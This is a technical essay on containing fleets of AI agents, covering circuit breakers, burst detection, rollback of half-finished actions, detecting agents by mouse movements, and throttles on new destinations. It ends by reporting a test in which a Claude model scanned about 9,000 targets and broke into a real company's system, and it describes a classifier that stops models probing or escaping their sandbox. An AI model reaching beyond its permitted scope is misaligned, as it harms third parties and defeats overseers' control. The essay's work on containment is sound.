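Opening a breaker stops only new requests. Resilience4j doesn't interrupt calls that it has already permitted, and in the overload example about 230 requests were still waiting at the site when the breaker tripped. The gateway can't recall them, and those that get no answer may still have taken effect. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an HTTP error alone doesn't prove that nothing happened. The gateway's log therefore needs a category for unknown outcomes, and somebody must check these against the site's records before an agent repeats the action.

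A stopped agent may also have output or tool calls waiting elsewhere in the operator's system. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in the servers that run AI models, where leftover work from an old task can take effect after the user has changed the instructions. The system it describes first withdraws the old run's permission to publish output or change anything, then cleans up. A gateway could follow the same order after its circuit breaker trips.

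**Half-finished transactions are harder to handle.** Suppose an agent is moving a resident's appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, and the breaker trips after the agent cancels Tuesday but before it books Thursday. The resident now has no appointment. Database engineers handle long jobs like this with a saga, which splits the job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action that undoes its effect. Here the compensating action is to rebook Tuesday, but an open breaker blocks that too. The breaker therefore needs an exception for compensating actions, with its own limit so that they can't cause a second burst.

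*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that every tool with a reversible effect name its compensating action in advance, so that the breaker can call it to undo the effect. Irreversible actions, such as payments, would need review before they run. Asking the model to work out the compensating action is riskier because it may invent a wrong one, an objection *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) raises to an earlier system. Even the right compensating action can fail. For example, a cancelled appointment can't be restored if someone else has taken the slot.

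Few systems can roll back an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the part of its design that is furthest ahead of current systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that sites accept an identifier for each task and be able to reverse everything done under it. Until sites offer that, the agent can book the Thursday appointment before it cancels the Tuesday one, so that if the breaker trips between the two steps, the resident has two appointments instead of none.

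The agent also needs to know why its request failed. If it receives only a generic error, it may retry or look for another way to book, such as a contact form. A useful refusal would include the reason (a breaker has stopped all the operator's traffic to this site), when to expect a change, and an instruction not to try another route. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent unable to finish report what it has done, explain why it stopped, suggest what the user could do, and save its state.

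Microsoft suggests that a breaker could also store refused requests and replay them later. This could be harmful with agents, because hundreds of old booking requests would reach the site at once when the breaker closed, some from residents who had since booked by telephone.

Whether traffic should resume automatically depends on why the breaker tripped. After an overload, automatic trials make sense if they test the demand as well as the site. For example, the breaker could admit 50 agents at their normal pace of one request every 30 seconds, then 100, and stop at 150, the most the site can handle. If the breaker tripped because agents cancelled a run of appointments, a successful trial would cancel another, so a person should find the cause first. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a human takes over the incident when the breaker opens. *Distributional AGI Safety* allows full operation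 to resume only after the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, contained. The operator must also decide who may stop and restart a whole fleet, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats as a formal right to be assigned in advance.

### When a breaker makes a partial failure total

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022) that modern systems are built to fail in part, and that a breaker turns a partial failure into a complete one. His example is a database that stores its records on three groups of machines by first letter, A to H, I to R and S to Z. If many people named Aaron sign up at once, the first group is overloaded while the other two work normally. The breaker is useless if it doesn't trip, but if it does, users in the other two groups lose a service that was working for them.

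The usual solution is to give each part of a service its own breaker, and Microsoft warns against using a single breaker for a resource with several independent providers. Brooker doubts that separate breakers solve the problem, because a client generally has no information about how the service is divided, and mostly shouldn't have it. For example, an operator's gateway can't determine that the town keeps appointments for the north and south of town on different machines. The site could name the overloaded part in its error messages, but both sides would have to agree on a format.

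Brooker's objection is weaker when the breaker trips because of what the agents are doing. The gateway doesn't need to know anything about the town's machines to detect that an agent is calling the cancellation tool. It can open the breaker for cancellations and still allow booking and reading, so that a resident's agent can look up the opening hours. This works best for tool calls, which carry the tool's name. On an ordinary web page, the gateway would have to infer the function from the request's address or content.

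Using more breakers also lets more requests through before any of them trips. If the site has six functions and each breaker allows 50 requests in ten seconds, 300 can pass without a trip. Each breaker also handles less traffic, so it takes longer to reach its minimum volume. The operator would still need one breaker on total traffic to guard against overload, and would need to set the narrower breakers for harmful actions to trip much earlier.

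In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022), Brooker reports that several readers suggested breakers should stop only retries and still send first attempts. That would help against retry storms, but it wouldn't stop any requests in the cancellation example, because they are all first attempts.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Unlike alerts and manual off switches, a circuit breaker doesn't depend on a person acting in time. Not having one cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the incident. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

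Knight used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had once counted the shares bought and stopped when an order was complete, but a change in 2005 had moved the count out of the function. When the new orders activated the old code, the server kept sending smaller orders to exchanges even after the customers' orders were complete.

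Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that identified the router and the error before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. In about 45 minutes after the open, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, almost 1,500 trades a second.

Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, fell behind when volume was high, and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. The account where the shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the router.

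Staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and an off switch is of little use if operators try to repair the system first. Staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

A classical breaker would probably have stayed closed, because the exchanges were accepting and executing the orders. According to the SEC, Knight lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and a procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally. A breaker that tripped when the shares traded exceeded the shares ordered would not have required any information about the faulty code. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss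 limits, but it had none for the router.

The SEC had adopted a rule for this kind of risk in November 2010. The market access rule, Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would push a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders of abnormal price or size, judged one by one or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The firm must have direct and exclusive control over these financial checks, review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify them. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, as SEC (2013) announced.

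The rule requires a broker to reject individual orders that break a limit, but it does not prescribe a three-state breaker. Its main lesson for agents is that the broker must check the combined total before its orders leave, even though the exchange may have its own defences, including market-wide trading halts. A similar rule for the appointment site would make the operator, not the town, responsible for what its 600 agents send together.

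## Detecting a burst against one target

Before an operator's gateway can stop 600 agents together, it has to detect that their combined traffic to the appointment site is abnormal. It must group and count the right requests, compare the count with what is normal for the site, and do both within seconds. A test that trips at the first sign of a rise also trips on harmless fluctuations, so faster detection brings more false alarms. Network engineers have worked on this problem for decades to catch attacks and sudden crowds on websites. That their methods will also work for AI agents is mostly an inference.

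### What to count together

A grouping key is the attribute by which a gateway groups requests to count them. Suppose the operator's agents normally send 90,000 requests a minute to thousands of sites, including 120 a minute to the appointment site. Then the 600 agents start looking for free slots, and the appointment site gets 1,200 requests in a minute. The grouping key determines whether the gateway detects the increase.

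| Grouping key | Count in that minute | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 2 for each of 600 agents | No change |
| Credential, each shared by 20 agents | 40 for each of 30 credentials | No change |
| Operator | About 91,000 | 1% higher |
| Target | 1,200 | Ten times higher |

The burst doesn't show up in counts by agent, because no agent does anything unusual, or in counts by operator, because the operator's other traffic hides the increase.

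Network monitoring follows the same rule. A monitor finds the victim of an attack by grouping traffic by destination and counting the distinct sources, according to *A survey of sketches in traffic measurement* (2020). Grouping by source and counting destinations instead finds a sender that contacts unusually many sites, which matters for limiting reach. *In-Network Volumetric DDoS Victim Identification Using Programmable Commodity Switches* (Ding, Savi and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason to group by destination: attackers can forge the address they send from, but not the victim's. Similarly, an agent might obtain a second credential or start ten helpers, but its requests still have to go to the site.

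The operator must also decide what counts as one target. If the gateway groups by site name, the town's booking and library pages get separate counts even if they run on the same overloaded server. If it groups by network address, it may count the town's pages together with unrelated sites at the same hosting company. *Cardinality is Not Enough* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recommends also counting by blocks of neighbouring addresses, since many web services run on a cluster of machines in one block and an attack on the block can disable them all. A gateway can group requests in several ways at once, including by each function of a site.

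### Counting in little memory

A gateway that tracks a million targets can keep each target's count in a table. At 12 bytes per target for the identifier and count, the table takes 12 MB, which an ordinary server can easily hold. Memory becomes scarce when the gateway uses many grouping keys, counts distinct agents for every target, or does its counting inside a network switch. Engineers then use sketches, which are small data structures that give approximate counts.

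The count-min sketch, introduced in *An Improved Data Stream Summary* (Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2003), estimates the number of requests to each target. It's a grid of counters with *d* rows and *w* columns. Each row has its own hash function, which turns a target's name into a column number. The number looks random but is always the same for that name. For each request, the gateway adds one to the target's counter in every row. To estimate a target's total, it takes the smallest of the target's *d* counters.

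Other targets share those counters, so each counter is either correct or too high. The smallest one has the least added to it. With *w* = *e*/*ε* columns and *d* = ln(1/*δ*) rows, both rounded up, the estimate exceeds the true count by at most *ε* times the total number of requests, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. (Here *e* is about 2.718.)

On average, other targets inflate a counter by at most 1/*w* = *ε*/*e* of all requests. A quantity that can't be negative exceeds *e* times its average with a probability of at most 1/*e*, so one row is too high by more than *ε* of all requests at most 37% of the time. The probability that all *d* rows are that far off at once is at most *e*^(−*d*), which is no more than *δ*.

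Suppose a gateway passes 100,000 requests in ten seconds and can tolerate an overcount of 10. Then *ε* is 0.0001 and each row needs 27,183 counters. If *δ* is 1%, five rows are enough, and the sketch takes about 0.5 MB. But with a million targets, the expected number with a larger overcount could be as high as 10,000. Using 14 rows, which take about 1.5 MB, brings that number below one. Because the sketch never undercounts, the gateway won't miss a burst, but an overcount can cause a false trip. The gateway can guard against false trips by starting an exact count for any target whose estimate crosses the threshold.

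Counting distinct agents is harder, because the gateway must avoid counting the same agent twice. HyperLogLog estimates the number without storing a list of agents. It hashes each agent's identifier into a string of random-looking bits. Half of these strings start with 1, a quarter with 01, an eighth with 001, and so on. About one string in 1,024 has its first 1 in tenth place, so if such a string appears, the gateway has probably received requests from roughly a thousand agents. Repeated requests from an agent produce the same string, so they don't change the estimate.

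A single lucky string would distort this estimate. HyperLogLog therefore uses the first few bits to sort agents into *m* groups and stores, for each group *j*, the furthest position *M_j* at which a first 1 has appeared in the remaining bits. It combines the groups with a type of average that reduces the influence of extreme values:

estimate = *α* *m*² / (2^(−*M*₁) + … + 2^(−*M_m*))

The constant *α* corrects a known bias. Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues proved in *HyperLogLog* (2007) that the typical error is about 1.04/√*m*. With 2,048 groups, the error is about 2% and the method needs 1.5 kB of memory, even for a billion distinct items. The error is larger with fewer groups. Gerin simulated 128 groups in *HyperLogLog for probabilists* (2026), and the estimate was at least 10% too low about 13% of the time and at least 10% too high about 14% of the time. Database systems such as Redis and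 BigQuery use the method. It is still the practical standard according to *Arithmetic Variable LogLog* (2026), although newer variants need less memory for the same accuracy.

The gateway doesn't need HyperLogLog for the appointment site. If a breaker trips at 150 distinct agents, the gateway can store up to 150 identifiers of 8 bytes each. This gives an exact count and takes at most 1.2 kB per target, and far less for the many targets that only a few agents visit. A row of 1,024 bits takes only 128 bytes. Each agent's identifier sets one bit, and 150 agents set about 140 because some share a bit. If *z* of the *b* bits are still unset, the formula *b* ln(*b*/*z*) corrects for the sharing and gives about 150. HyperLogLog becomes worthwhile when thresholds are in the thousands.

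Ding and colleagues combined the two ideas by replacing each counter in a count-min sketch with a row of bits. This let a network switch estimate the number of distinct sources for every destination and report any destination above a fixed threshold. On recorded traffic from a fast network link, the method scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 means it reported every such destination and no others. They defined a victim as a destination above the threshold, so the score measures how accurately the method counted sources, not whether anyone was attacking those destinations.

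### Deciding that a count is too high

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as 50 requests in ten seconds. It works well for a site whose capacity the operator knows, but the same threshold would be far too low for a large newspaper's site and too high for a parish website.

A moving average adapts to each target. The gateway might trip when the current rate is more than three times the average of the previous ten minutes. But a slow rise pulls the average up with it. If traffic grows by 10% every minute, the current rate never gets much above 1.6 times the ten-minute average, so the breaker stays closed. Traffic that starts at 2 requests a second passes the site's capacity of 5 after about ten minutes and reaches 20 after about 25 minutes.

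The cumulative sum test adds up small excesses until they amount to something:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *m* − *k*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the number of requests in second *t*, *m* is the normal number, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The test raises an alarm when the sum *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. *S* doesn't rise when traffic is at or below *m* + *k*, and it never drops below zero, so quiet periods can't build up a negative total that would hide a later burst.

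With *m* = 2, *k* = 1 and *h* = 20, a flow of 20 requests a second adds 17 to *S* each second. *S* is 17 after one second and 34 after two, which raises the alarm. A flow of 4 a second adds 1 each second and raises the alarm after 21 seconds. A steady flow of 3 a second or less never raises it. The table compares the three rules for a site that normally gets 2 requests a second.

| Rule | Jump to 20 a second | Jump to 4 a second | Growth of 10% a minute |
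|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 requests in 10 seconds | About 2 seconds | Never | About 10 minutes |
| More than 3 times the ten-minute average | About 2 seconds | Never | Never |
| Cumulative sum | 2 seconds | 21 seconds | About 6 minutes |

Only the cumulative sum catches the slow rise before it overloads the site. It also trips at 4 requests a second, which the site could serve, so these settings are too strict if overload is the only concern. Setting *k* to 3 fixes this by making *m* + *k* equal the site's capacity of 5 requests a second. *S* is then the number of requests waiting at the site, and an alarm at *h* = 20 means that a new request would wait more than four seconds.

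This is the same arithmetic as a leaky bucket that holds *h* units and leaks *m* + *k* a second.

Real traffic isn't steady, so the sum can pass 20 by chance. If requests arrive randomly and independently at an average of exactly 3 a second, this takes about three minutes on average. At the normal 2 a second, false alarms are a little more than a year apart. So *m* + *k* should be comfortably above any rate the operator wants to allow for long. Agents started by the same timer would cause more false alarms than this calculation suggests, because their requests wouldn't be independent.

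The operator must also choose *m*. A town's site may get 2 requests a second on a weekday morning and almost none at night, so the same hour in previous weeks is a better guide than a single yearly average. If the gateway keeps updating *m* from the last few minutes, the cumulative sum can miss a slow rise, just as the moving average can.

### A million targets

A false alarm about once a year sounds harmless, but a large gateway runs the test on many targets. Suppose it tests a million targets every minute, and each test has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm:

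1,000,000 targets × 1,440 minutes × 1/1,000,000 = 1,440 false trips a day

If there are also five real bursts a day and the gateway catches them all, only about one trip in 290 is real. Staff who investigate the trips will soon stop taking them seriously. Keeping false trips below one a day would require each test to have a false-alarm chance of less than one in 1.44 billion. The cumulative sum test with the settings above, run on a million sites with normal traffic, would produce around 2,000 false trips a day, slightly more than the one-in-a-million test.

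Skipping targets that receive too few requests for a burst to be plausible greatly reduces false trips. If only 10,000 of the million targets remain, false trips fall to about 14 a day. An operator whose agents use 1,000 sites would see one or two a day.

The gateway could also wait for two abnormal minutes in a row. If the minutes were independent, the chance of a false trip would fall to one in a trillion, but a popular event that makes one minute abnormal usually makes the next one abnormal too. Waiting the extra minute also lets another 1,200 requests reach the site if they arrive at 20 a second. The gateway can reduce both problems by slowing the traffic at the first alarm and stopping it only if the alarm persists.

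### When the demand is real

None of these tests can identify why traffic rose. When 600 residents' assistants look for appointments at nine o'clock, the alarm correctly detects a statistical rise in traffic, even though every request is legitimate.

A study of government services by Schmitz and colleagues, published in August 2026 with the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives some idea of how such surges happen. It defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. Its broad definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

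The researchers looked for cases in 13 areas of government across 12 countries. A language model with web search named 2,288 candidate services. A person screened these, models researched and reviewed the remaining cases, and a person checked the results. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to make, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. This left 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of these cases.

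Some of the surges are large. German social courts reported 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before, and some of the courts attribute the increase largely to AI-written claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. But the study can't establish that AI caused the surges or how common they are. Only 25 of the study's cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release.

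The cases are also a poor sample of what a gateway would detect. In 87% of them, AI helped people write long texts with little effort, and an increase in such texts spread over a year wouldn't trip a breaker that measures activity in ten-second windows. Bursts of automated form submissions may be missing from the cases because, as Schmitz and colleagues point out, officials can recognise AI-written text from its content, but an agent's entries in a short form may look just like a person's.

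Their risk matrix lists 13 factors that may predict how likely a service is to be flooded and how bad the result would be. Likelihood depends on what agents can do, who has access to them, how easily they can use the service's interface, how much effort an application used to take, and how much an applicant stands to gain. Severity depends on the service's spare capacity, budget, and legal duties, since an office that must answer every request can't discard the excess. They expect the highest near-term risk where a successful application is worth money and complicated paperwork has kept people from applying, as with tax returns and court claims. The matrix draws on theory and earlier surges as well as the cases, and nobody has yet tested whether it predicts flooding.

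Governments had added friction in 14 of the 84 cases. Japanese authorities, for instance, blocked submissions to a public consultation by network address. Fees, caps and required in-person visits are quick to introduce and have worked in earlier surges, but they tend to deter poorer people and those less comfortable with technology. Redesigning a service avoids this but can take years. Friction also does little about longer requests, since a cap on the number of letters still allows a letter of 4,000 pages.

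A circuit breaker is a very fast form of friction and is likely to have the same drawback. If it blocks every assistant at nine o'clock, the appointments go to residents who can sit at a computer at that hour. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for the most exposed services, so that they can enforce a limit per applicant. On the appointment site, a limit of one booking per resident would keep a person with ten agents from taking ten slots. It would still let 600 residents' agents load the page at once, so the site would also need a queue.

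### Telling a crowd from an attack

Ding and colleagues note that a high number of senders is necessary for this kind of attack but doesn't prove one, because a popular event also produces it. Zhao and colleagues similarly object to counting distinct connections alone, because the count doesn't distinguish attackers from busy but legitimate machines.

In the classic study *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich (2002) compared server logs from two real crowds with password-guessing attacks and with traffic from Code Red, a worm that spread among web servers in 2001. One crowd visited a site where viewers played along with a television show, and the other visited a site with results from Chile's 1999 presidential election.

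The visitors' networks helped separate crowds from attacks. In the two crowds, 42.7% and 82.9% of the networks had sent the site requests before the surge, compared with at most about 14% in the Code Red traffic. A real audience comes largely from networks where somebody already used the site, while the worm's requests came from whichever machines it had infected. The size and length of the surge didn't separate crowds from attacks, and neither did the share of individual visitors the site had seen before, which was small in every event.

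People in a crowd also made requests more slowly as the site slowed down, because they had to wait for each page, while the attacking machines sent requests at a fixed rate. Crowds requested a few pages very often and many others occasionally, but nearly all the malicious requests went to one to three files.

Jung and colleagues suggested that an overloaded site use the first two signals, known networks and request rates, to choose which requests to drop. They acknowledged that this is unfair to people on small networks, because those networks are less likely to have sent the site traffic before.

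AI agents would probably weaken all three signals, though nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with agents. If the residents' assistants run in a cloud company's data centre, their requests come from networks that are new to the town's site, and legitimate demand looks like an attack. If a hostile web page misleads agents running in people's own browsers, the unwanted requests come from familiar home networks and look like a legitimate crowd. Agents that check a page every 30 seconds keep the same rate even when the site is slow, and 600 agents with the same task all request the same page.

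The operator can avoid part of this problem by having the breaker slow traffic based on volume alone, because an overload harms the site whatever its cause. The cause matters more when deciding what to do next, such as whether to queue or discard the requests.

### Telling agents from people

A site may want to slow agents without slowing people. Since agents increasingly use real browsers, researchers have looked for differences in how agents and people behave. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven browsing agents with human users on a test website, where they booked flights, shopped and used a forum. Some agents had the same browser fingerprint (the technical details a browser reveals about itself), so fingerprints did little to tell those agents apart.

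Mouse movements are more promising. Akamai, which delivers websites and sells bot protection, has published its own research on a detector that uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to learn how the mouse events in a sequence relate to one another. The detector can therefore work with short sequences, which matters because agents move the mouse so little. A typical agent appears at one point, moves directly to another and clicks. Akamai found that gaps between an agent's mouse events were often 2 to 3 seconds, which it attributes to the model "thinking" between actions.

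The people Akamai's detector mistook for agents tended to open a page, click one link and leave. A resident who checks the appointment site for a free slot and finds none behaves the same way. Akamai expects further training to reduce these errors, but a vendor's own results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on other sites.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) casts doubt on the thinking pause as the main signal. The researchers started with 17 measures of behaviour and expected to find that agents pause, think and act in a cycle. The two measures that proved necessary were the rate of mouse events and the variation in how long the mouse button stays down, which is close to zero for agents. Both come from the software that controls the browser, not from the model's reasoning, so a developer could probably change them by adding random movements and varying the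 clicks. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), a guide to keeping AI out of online surveys, considers mouse and typing patterns hard for agents to imitate consistently but warns that newer models already vary their mouse movements.

Even a good detector would flag many people by mistake if most visits came from people. Suppose agents make 5% of 10,000 visits, and the detector flags 95% of the agent visits and 2% of the human ones. Blocking every flagged visit would stop 475 agent visits and 190 human visits, so more than a quarter of the blocked visits would be human.

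A site can collect mouse data only from visitors who load its pages in a browser, so this kind of detector can't help with tool calls. An operator-side gateway doesn't need one because its traffic is already known to come from agents. If agents identified themselves with signed requests, the site would have to guess much less, but its owners would still have to decide whether residents who send agents should get slower responses than those who use the site themselves.

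## Limiting how many targets an agent can reach

An agent that sends one request to each of 9,000 sites does not trigger any test for a burst of requests to one target. Limiting its reach requires fault isolation, which means dividing a system to contain failures. The main forms are bulkheads, cells and lists of permitted destinations, all in everyday use. The closest precedent for agents is a 2002 research project that limited how many new machines an infected computer could contact.

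### Bulkheads

A bulkhead is a wall that divides a ship's hull into watertight compartments, so a leak floods only one of them. Nygard's *Release It!* brought the term into software, where it means setting aside a separate pool of a scarce resource, such as memory or connections, for each service the program depends on. Netflix's Hystrix combined bulkheads with circuit breakers.

Suppose the operator's gateway can hold 100 connections open at once, one per request, and the agents use 20 sites. Each site gets 4 requests a second and answers in half a second, so it occupies 2 connections on average, and all 20 occupy 40. Then the appointment site hangs. The gateway waits 30 seconds before it gives up on a request, and the stuck tasks keep sending 4 a second, so they would eventually occupy 4 × 30 = 120 connections, more than the gateway has. The other 19 sites need 38, which leaves 62, and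 the stuck tasks fill those in about 15 seconds. From then on, agents that never use the appointment site, such as one searching the library catalogue, also have to wait.

With bulkheads, each site has its own pool of 5 connections. The appointment site's pool fills in 1.25 seconds, and the gateway then immediately refuses further requests to that site. The other 19 pools work as before. The drawback is that a busy site can't use another site's idle connections. If the library gets a harmless rush of 12 requests a second, it needs 6 connections and has only 5, even though half the connections in most other pools are unused.

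Bulkheads protect the operator's other work, but they don't stop an agent from reaching new sites. A gateway that created a pool for every new site would create 9,000 pools for an agent scanning 9,000 targets.

### Cells

A cell is a complete, independent copy of a service that handles a share of its users. The operator of 600 agents could run 12 cells of 50, each with its own gateway, credentials and memory. If a bad setting makes every agent in one cell check the appointment page twice a minute, the site gets about 1.7 requests a second (50 ÷ 30), which it can serve. A misleading note in one cell's shared memory affects 50 agents instead of 600, as long as agents in different cells can't exchange messages.

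Cells don't help when something outside them causes a burst. If the town releases appointments at nine o'clock, agents in all 12 cells respond at once. The 12 gateways would still have to share one count per target to detect the burst, and a failure of that shared counter can affect every cell.

### Lists of permitted destinations

Only a list of allowed sites directly limits how many sites an agent can reach. The gateway refuses any request to a site that isn't on the list. If the list has 20 sites and the operator has closed every other route out, the agent can contact at most 20. A list of forbidden sites is much weaker, because nobody can name in advance the, say, 9,000 addresses that a scan will try.

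A list can also specify what an agent may do at each site. For example, it might let an agent read the library catalogue but make bookings only on the appointment site. Google's Chrome browser also limits which sites its own agent may use.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses very short lists of allowed destinations in its testing. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic by default. It also sets out practices for outside partners who test the hacking abilities of unreleased models. By default, the test environment should connect only to the service that runs the model, and the partner should check this before every evaluation. Partners whose tests need the internet must work out separately with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope.

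Anthropic also uses an automatic stop when it tests models, though not for agents that run errands for the public. A classifier watches for a model that aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. When it detects any of these, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is in effect a circuit breaker that trips when a model's reach changes.

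### The virus throttle

A fixed list suits an operator who knows in advance where the agents need to go. A throttle on new destinations lets agents go anywhere but limits how quickly they can reach new places. The idea dates from 2002, when Williamson noted in *Throttling Viruses* that an infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes connections more slowly and mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently.

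Matthew Williamson, who worked at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory in Bristol, told ITBusiness.ca that work on the throttle began around the time of the Code Red and Nimda worms, which spread much faster than anything his team had seen. The throttle works without any knowledge of a worm's code. Anti-virus programs recognised a virus by its code, so someone first had to catch and analyse it, and by then a fast worm had already spread.

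Twycross and Williamson, in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003), describe a working version. It keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines, called the working set, and a queue for connections to new ones:

1. If the destination is in the working set, the connection goes through immediately.
2. If it isn't, but the set has fewer than five entries, the throttle adds the destination and lets the connection through.
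3. Otherwise, the connection waits in the queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue, along with any others to the same destination. That destination replaces the oldest one in the working set. If the queue is empty and the set is full, the throttle drops the oldest entry, which makes room for one new destination.
5. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle refuses all further connections from the machine.

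A machine can contact its five recent destinations without limit, so the throttle restricts how many targets it can reach but not how often it contacts any one of them. Steps 3 and 4 are a leaky bucket that queues requests. Step 5 is a circuit breaker without a half-open state, since a person has to look at the machine before it reconnects.

Delaying connections instead of refusing them makes mistakes cheap. If a healthy program opens eight new connections at once, three of them wait a few seconds and nothing fails. The queue also doubles as the detector. A program that tries *v* new destinations a second adds *v* connections to the queue each second, and the throttle removes one. The queue therefore reaches its limit *Q* after about

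*Q* / (*v* − 1) seconds

With *Q* = 100, a program that tries to contact 20 new machines a second should be stopped after 5.3 seconds. If it tries to contact one or fewer a second, the queue never grows.

### Tests on worms and on users

Twycross and Williamson ran real worms on an isolated network, along with a harmless test worm whose speed they could set. *Virus Throttling* (Williamson, Twycross and colleagues, 2003) adds results for lower speeds.

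| Program | New connections tried per second | Time until the stop | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 2 | 106 seconds | 104 |
| Test worm | 5 | 26.5 seconds | 25 |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.4 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.9 seconds | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

The formula fits the test worm well up to 100 connections a second. The throttle stopped the two real worms sooner than the formula predicts, probably because they sent their attempts in bunches. Slammer caused large disruptions across the internet in January 2003. *Slamdunk* (Ször and Perriot, 2003) explains that the worm was only 376 bytes long and sent itself to random addresses in an endless loop.

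A throttle protects other machines from the one it runs on, so its value depends on how many machines have one. A single machine without a throttle can keep infecting others for as long as it runs. In tests on a network of 16 vulnerable computers, each repeated ten times, the Nimda worm infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes when none had throttles. When every machine had a throttle, the worm didn't spread at all. Throttles on half the machines made little difference to the spread, though they cut the worm's traffic by more than half. With throttles on 12 of the 16, Nimda had reached about half the machines after 20 minutes.

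An operator is better placed than the owners of those 16 computers because it can send all its agents through one throttled gateway, but it can't control other operators' agents.

Normal users hardly noticed the throttle. Three people used it for two months and made about 82,000 connections. Of these, 98% went through without delay. The longest delay was five seconds and happened once. The queue never held more than five connections, below the limit of 100. Three users are a small sample, but simulations on recorded traffic also suggested that the throttle would have little effect on web browsing.

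Some legitimate programs contact many different machines quickly, as worms do. Williamson, Twycross and colleagues give web crawlers, network scanners and notification services as examples, and consider them hard to throttle. An AI agent that gathers information from dozens of sites has more in common with a crawler than with an office worker of 2003. A modern web page also loads images, scripts and advertisements from many other machines, so a single page would fill a working set of five. A throttle for agents would probably have to count the sites an agent opens but not the machines that supply parts of a page.

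The settings can differ by activity. Williamson's *Design, Implementation and Test of an Email Virus Throttle* (2003) applied the same idea to e-mail, where people write to new addresses much less often than they open new websites. The data suggested a working set of about 20 addresses and one new address every ten minutes. An operator could likewise set a loose throttle for sites that agents only read and a much tighter one for sites where they submit forms or pay.

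The throttle counts repeated attempts to reach the same unresponsive machine as separate connections, so an agent that kept retrying one dead link could fill the queue and be stopped. A later variant avoids this by counting only the different destinations in the queue.

### The limit in Windows XP

Microsoft built a related limit into Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in 2004. It allowed up to ten unanswered outgoing connection attempts at a time and queued the rest. A scanning worm's attempts pile up because it tries many addresses where no machine answers, while ordinary programs mostly contact machines that answer right away. The limit applied only to unanswered attempts, whether or not the destination was new, so a worm with a list of working addresses would rarely have reached it.

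File-sharing programs did hit the limit, because they try to reach many computers at once, and some users altered a system file to raise it. Microsoft turned the limit off by default in 2009, with Service Pack 2 for Windows Vista. The likely reasons are that it slowed legitimate programs and that scanning worms had become less common, partly because Windows now came with its firewall switched on. A throttle on AI agents could also be turned off if it often interrupts useful work.

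### A scan of 9,000 targets

No throttle on how many targets an AI agent can reach seems to be documented, but a recent incident shows the behaviour one would need to stop. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking abilities. In one test, an internal research model had to find a secret piece of text on a practice machine. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look. When the model couldn't reach the practice machine, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later stopped, after concluding that the company was real.

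Anthropic's closer analysis, published in September, reported that the practice machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours and that the model then searched for it. The model's scan of neighbouring network addresses took only 28 of the run's roughly 1,330 actions. If that scan accounts for the 9,000 targets, each of those actions reached more than 300 targets on average. The scan would have used little of a cap on tool calls, but it would have immediately raised a count of new destinations.

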